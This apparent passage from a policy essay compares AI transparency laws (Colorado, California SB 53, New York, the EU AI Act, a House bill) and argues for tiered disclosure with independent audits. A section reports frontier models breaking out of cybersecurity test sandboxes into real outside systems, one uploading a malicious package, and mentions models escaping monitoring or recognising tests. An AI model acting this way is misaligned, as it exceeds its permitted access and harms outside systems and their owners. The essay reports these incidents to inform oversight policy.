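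The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The 2024 law never took effect.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a decision | Yes, with a description of the system | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, and how the system contributed | A description of the decision and of the system's role, within 30 days |
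| Personal data used | Types and sources, given automatically | Types, categories and sources, on request |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, limits, training data, and testing for performance and bias | Uses, limits and categories of training data |
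| Annual impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Public website statements | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Withholding a trade secret from a consumer | Must tell the consumer and give a basis | Must tell the consumer |

KUNC reported in a headline that the new bill would drop a requirement "that companies explain how their technology works", which is only loosely true. The 2024 law would have required an employer to tell a rejected applicant, for example, that the program ranked her low because she lacked a certificate, but it would not have required anyone to explain how the program weighed certificates against experience, let alone what its parameters did.

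KUNC's later report, by contrast, understated the new disclosure duty by describing it as merely notifying consumers that a company is using AI. An employer must also tell a rejected applicant what part the software played, and she can ask for its name, version and developer. She has lost the right to know why the software counted against her. An employer could comply by writing, "We rejected your application. Software scored it, and our recruiter used the score to choose whom to interview."

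Borrowers lose less, because federal law already makes lenders give specific reasons for refusing a loan. Employers have no similar general duty.

If an applicant gets a human review under the new law, the employer's reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the original evidence, avoid simply deferring to the software, and have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind its output. This is more demanding than the 2024 law, which didn't define human review. But the applicant has to make her case without knowing the factors behind her score. If the program marked her down for a two-year career gap, she might not think to mention that she had been caring for her father.

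A rejected applicant may not get a review at all. If an employer rejects 10,000 people, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 250 hours. That is technically feasible, but the employer might argue that it is not commercially reasonable.

The loss of the impact assessments is harder for the public to notice because the public would never have seen them. But they would have given the attorney general regular evidence about bias, and a rejected applicant can't tell from her rejection letter that a program rejects far more women than men. Developers and deployers still have to keep records for three years, and discrimination remains illegal, so an investigator could ask for evidence later, but only after somebody suspected a problem.

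The new law also exempts most health care. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except that they must disclose more when software helps decide who gets financial assistance. The normal duties still apply when a hospital hires staff. Insurers covered by Colorado's own rules on algorithms were exempt under the 2024 law and remain exempt for their insurance business.

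Weiser's office has to write rules by 1 January to clarify what companies must tell people after an adverse decision. The law allows but doesn't require the rules to include standards for describing a system's role in a way consumers can understand. The office published a draft on 6 October 2026. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. Privacy and consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. As of 20 November, the law was still due to start on 1 January, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

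### The reasons people gave

Companies mostly objected to the work involved. The Sum & Substance reports that tech companies thought the detailed disclosures about discrimination would force AI developers out of the state, and that some companies and educational institutions feared appeals would occupy most of their staff. After the new bill passed, the Colorado Technology Association called it more workable for start-ups and small businesses.

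The costs may well be real, but their size is hard to judge. In October 2026, Crenshaw was still complaining that the state had published no estimate of what even the slimmer law's rules would cost. Without one, legislators couldn't tell whether giving a rejected applicant a reason would cost an employer a few cents or a few hundred dollars.

Polis said the framework would protect consumers and support innovation. He had expressed "reservations" when he signed the 2024 law, and he later supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). A later change in public opinion can't explain those initial reservations.

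Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the replacement "more of a notice bill" and said it offered less consumer protection than he would have liked. He didn't argue that the disclosures he was cutting were useless or harmful, and he had proposed the list of 20 characteristics only nine months earlier. He seems to have retreated because he needed votes.

Unions and consumer groups also supported the replacement, but their coalition, the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, called it a "good first step" and said there was still work to do to make big tech companies transparent. The coalition liked that the new law offered a clearer way to hold developers responsible for discrimination. The law divides fault between developers and deployers, and it cancels contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The coalition was choosing between whole packages,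 much as the English jurors chose between systems, and it could accept this one while still wanting everything the 2024 law had promised.

Representative Javier Mabrey complained more bluntly that "black boxes" were deciding who gets jobs and housing, and that the bill did far too little about it. He still voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none.

None of the supporters whom KUNC and The Sum & Substance quote made the usual arguments against disclosure, such as that applicants would game the systems, that nobody would read the disclosures, or that publishing them would help criminals. Protecting trade secrets can't explain much either, because the 2024 law already let companies withhold them. The new law exempts information that would compromise legally required programmes against fraud and money laundering, but the legislature could have made that narrow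 exception without dropping the requirement to give rejected job applicants reasons.

### Did anyone consult informed public opinion?

In October 2025, the same month that Polis convened his working group, Stanford held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's law. The poll's project page gives no results, so it isn't evidence that informed Coloradans wanted fewer duties.

It is unclear whether legislators used the poll. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at the Senate committee hearing on 5 May. Twelve supported the bill, ten wanted to amend it, and one, who had run the working group's meetings, was neutral. The ten included business groups and consumer advocates, who presumably wanted opposite changes. None of the 23 is listed as representing Stanford or a polling organisation. Somebody may still have cited the poll, because the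 summary does not record the witnesses' arguments and the committee also received written testimony. But the governor, the sponsor and the lobbyists did not mention the poll when they gave reporters their reasons.

Ordinary polls suggest that the public didn't support the cuts. In the month Colorado abolished impact assessments, The Leadership Conference found that most Americans wanted companies to prove that their AI doesn't discriminate. The Californian survey on disclosing personal data showed support for a duty that Colorado kept, though only for people who ask. Neither poll focused on Coloradans, and respondents weren't told what the rules would cost. A fair briefing on those costs might have lowered support, particularly for duties on small employers.

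Most of the English jurors gave up explanations in medicine, and Colorado's new law exempts most health care, probably by coincidence. But most jurors kept at least a partial explanation in hiring, where Colorado's decision to stop requiring reasons will have the most effect. Nobody in Colorado seems to have disputed the jurors' view that rejected applicants can use an explanation.

Legislators don't have to follow polls, and they may have been right to accept a weaker law that companies would obey over a stronger one that might never have taken effect. Their votes are evidence of what organised groups could agree on. The working group deliberated for five months, and its members became willing to accept less disclosure. But they represented organisations and were bargaining in private over liability and appeals as well as disclosure, so their negotiated settlement doesn't prove that people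 stop wanting transparency once they understand AI.

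## What should transparency laws require of frontier developers?

Transparency laws should make frontier developers publish their safety plans, summaries of their test results and accounts of serious incidents, and show independent auditors the evidence behind them. California, New York and the European Union already require some of this. None of them makes developers publish model weights or source code, and neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

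### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework describing how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce that risk, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

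SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law doesn't require a developer to publish a finding that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 1,000.

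Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they are using internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public can't obtain either kind of report through the state's open records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual summary of incidents that doesn't name the companies.

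Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to read the full version. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for misleading statements about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own framework. The law also protects employees who assess safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations. Without an audit, these employees may be the only people who can compare a published summary with the full results.

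New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, and the grounds for redaction also match.

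New York is stricter about incidents and enforcement. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, including requirements to publish more. Large developers will fund the office.

Both states considered requiring audits. California's bill would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A law firm's summary on Mondaq, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, describes an annual independent audit in the version Hochul first signed, but the amended law has none. The laws require summaries of test results but not independent audits,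 though the two were equally popular in Verasight's poll.

### The European Union and Congress

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the main internet domains they collected it from. They must also prepare technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, and give companies that build on a model enough information to use it properly. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the office.

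A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. They also agree to publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce risks, but can leave out sensitive commercial information. With some exceptions, they must also have outside evaluators test these models.

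The Act comes closest to requiring developers to hand over code. The European Commission may evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. Officials and any experts they appoint must keep what they learn confidential. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million.

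A U.S. House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, to write disclosure rules within a year. Companies would have to publish summaries of their training data, the computing power they used, and the model's known limitations and test performance. They would also have to report the model's precautions on 12 sensitive subjects, including medical questions, hiring and loans, so the bill covers ordinary harms much more broadly than SB 53 does.

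H.R. 8094 allows redactions for security but doesn't list trade secrets as a reason. But it lets companies redact what they submit to the FTC as well as what they publish, so the agency might not see the full version either. A copy of PolicySoup's *H.R. 8094 (119th) Legislative Design* stored in August lists the bill as still in committee.

| | California | New York | EU | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
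| Status | In force | Starts January 2027 | In force | Not law |
| Published | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results | The same | Summary of training data, and some safety summaries under the code | Summary of training data, test performance, limitations and computing power |
| For the regulator only | Incident reports, and risks from internal use | The same | Technical documentation, incident reports, and full safety reports under the code | Personal or sensitive information, and details that would compromise security |
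| Reasons to withhold from the public | Trade secrets and security | The same | Commercial confidentiality and security | Security, but trade secrets are not listed |
| Who checks | Attorney general can sue | Oversight office, and attorney general can sue | AI Office can examine models | FTC |
| Must publish weights or code | No | No | No | No |

Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress for one national transparency rule instead of several state ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

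Their draft would probably suspend much of SB 53 but also introduce the audits that the states had dropped. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would each be audited twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

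Overriding state laws would make sense if the national rule required at least as much disclosure, because a company could then write one report instead of several. But if Congress suspended the state laws first and left an agency to write the replacement, developers could go a year or more without having to disclose anything to the American public.

### What developers disclose

Developers were becoming less open before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

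The index exaggerates the decline. The researchers made several questions stricter, left only nine of the 100 unchanged, and added companies they had not scored before. Without xAI and Midjourney, two of the new companies, the average rises to about 46. Six companies also scored in 2024 lost an average of 15.5 points, but Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost.

Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Only seven companies agreed to prepare a report for the index, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

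Companies said least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. They published more about safety tests, but usually not enough for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers couldn't tell whether the overlap had raised its scores.

The index suggests that SB 53 mostly requires what companies already did, though it covers models from the first half of 2025 and so can't show whether they are complying with the law. The California Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Making this compulsory is still useful, because a company can abandon a voluntary practice whenever it likes. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that leading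 companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken its framework, but requires it to publish and explain any significant change.

The index is also evidence against using the release of weights to measure transparency. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The House bill would exempt any "fully open-source model" without defining the term, so a company might argue that releasing its weights exempts it from disclosing what was in its training data.

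IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM may have less to lose by describing how it makes its models, because they don't compete with the most capable ones.

### When models broke out of their tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

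People can use these facts without seeing the model's weights, and rivals learn almost nothing from them about how to build Claude. Another developer can check whether its own test machines are online, and a regulator can ask for proof that they aren't. A company considering giving Claude access to its network learns that the model may carry on when it should stop and ask.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Similar cases at three developers look more like a weakness in how the industry tests its models than one company's carelessness. Nobody could have seen that pattern if each company had kept its incident quiet.

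California's SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report any of the four incidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody is reported to have been hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. New York uses the same definition. Both states could close this gap by adding unauthorised access to an outside computer system to the definition, whether or not it causes harm.

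The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over escapes from test environments, possibly in December 2026, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If developers conclude that disclosing an incident only leads to an investigation, they may search less carefully for the next one. A law can reduce that risk by penalizing companies less for incidents they report promptly than for those they hide.

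Anthropic was also judging its own models. An outsider would need the records of what each model did and wrote during the test to check Anthropic's finding that the models hadn't tried to conceal anything. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish those records, since they might include working attacks, but this doesn't justify withholding them from an auditor.

### Who should see what

The case for tiered disclosure is that the main objections to openness apply only when certain people get certain information. A criminal could misuse a working attack, for example, but an auditor could use it to check whether the developer had fixed the flaw. Similarly, a rival could copy a training recipe, but a regulator would have no commercial use for it because it doesn't sell models.

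| Type of disclosure | Best audience | Strongest objection | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Companies will promise very little if the law holds them to it | Set minimum contents, and require reasons for changes |
| Summary of safety tests | Public | The developer is marking its own work | An independent evaluator confirms the results |
| Full test questions, methods and failures | Evaluators and regulator | Developers could train on the questions, and criminals could copy the attacks | Private access, and publication of old tests once they are harmless |
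| Incident report | Regulator at once, then the public | Details could help attackers | Delay the technical details until the developer fixes the flaw |
| Training data | Summary for the public, full list for auditors | Rivals could copy the choice of data | Confidential review |
| Risks from internal use | Regulator, with a short public summary | It could reveal unreleased products | Leave out product details |
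| Weights and code | Selected auditors | Nobody can recall a stolen copy | Inspection on the developer's computers, with a log of all access |

A tiered law should require developers to publish information unless they can explain who would misuse it and how. Developers should still have to give anything they withhold to an independent party. SB 53 requires developers to justify redactions, but it doesn't require them to share the redacted material with an independent party.

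The law should also specify what summaries of test results must contain. Suppose a developer reports that its model never helped to plan an attack during testing. If it ran 30 tests, the model could still plausibly help up to about 10% of the time. With 300 tests, that figure falls to about 1%. (When no test finds a failure, the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of tests.) A summary that omits the number of tests is therefore nearly worthless. Even 300 clean results mean little if the questions were easy or the model could tell that it was being tested, so the summary should also describe how the tests were chosen and who ran them.

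### Can the checkers be trusted?

Tiered disclosure works only if the people who receive the private information can understand it and are willing to act on it. California chose an agency that mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires to receive it, and New York chose its financial regulator. Neither has long experience of judging whether a language model could help somebody make a virus, and both will have to compete with AI companies to hire people who have it.

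A regulator that lacks expertise can hire outside evaluators. The European Commission has the power to do this, and New York could pay for evaluators through its power to charge developers for its costs. A shortage of expertise is also a reason to publish more, because a university researcher may notice a flaw in a published test summary that the regulator missed.

Auditors may also be reluctant to upset a company that chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on this problem in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met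 the pollution limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

Deciding whether a model is safe is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so honest AI auditors could still be wrong. But a regulator could make them less dependent on developers in the same way as for pollution auditors, by collecting the fees and assigning an auditor to each developer. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers and few qualified auditors, the regulator would also need to watch for auditors who hope to work for the company they are auditing.

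Developers could abuse redactions, for instance by calling an embarrassing test result a trade secret. A regulator can discourage this by checking a random sample. Suppose a developer makes 200 redactions in a year and 20 of them are unjustified. If the regulator checks 20 at random, it has about an 89% chance of finding at least one unjustified redaction. It could then review the rest and make the developer publish anything it wrongly removed. SB 53 already requires developers to keep the full text, so this would add little work for them.

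Checks like these also make smaller fines effective. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million in sales by publishing a failed test, and a hidden failure has a 10% chance of coming out. If it comes out, the developer loses the sales anyway and pays a fine. Ignoring any extra damage to its reputation, the developer is better off on average hiding the result unless the fine is more than $450 million. If an audit raises the chance of discovery to 80%, a fine above $12.5 million is enough. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is too low in either case.

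The public would still have to take some findings on trust. An auditor can publish its conclusions, how it was paid, what it tested, and what the developer refused to show it, but readers can't repeat tests that remain secret. Using two auditors who don't see each other's work would reduce the need for trust, though not eliminate it. Publishing old tests later would also help, because an auditor who knows that outsiders will eventually check its work has a reason to be careful.

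### Why the juries don't settle the question

The English juries' medical votes are weak support for a law that requires little public disclosure, because the organisers supplied the accuracy figures. The jurors never had to wonder whether the 95% figure was true, who had measured it, or whether the seller had left out bad results.

A frontier developer's statement that its model is safe serves the same role as that 95%, and that statement needs checking. The jurors' votes can support a law that doesn't require a chatbot to explain every answer, but not one that lets its developer keep the safety tests secret.

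One way to apply the juries' findings to frontier models is to require less publication and more auditing. As the ICO suggested after the juries, people who accept an unexplained system when they know it is accurate may mainly want somebody competent to have checked it. On this view, the law should ensure that the public gets a reliable accuracy figure, as the organisers did for the jurors, and the best way to get one is to give auditors deep access. Long public documents would add little because few people would read them.

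The other reading is that the public can trust an overseer only if information is published broadly. An auditor can be incompetent, too friendly with the company, or looking for the wrong danger, and the public can't tell if the auditor is the only outsider who sees the information. This reading fits BritainThinks' participants, who wanted information published even if they wouldn't read it themselves.

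The second reading is stronger for facts that are easy and safe to publish, such as failure rates, the number of tests and accounts of incidents. Auditors make mistakes, and publishing these facts gives other people a chance to catch them. The first is stronger for weights, working attacks and current test questions, because nobody can take them back after publication. A law can follow each reading where it is stronger, but under either one, somebody outside the company has to be able to check its claims. Neither reading of the juries supports California's current approach, which lets developers publish a summary, redact it themselves, and keep the full version in their own files for five years.
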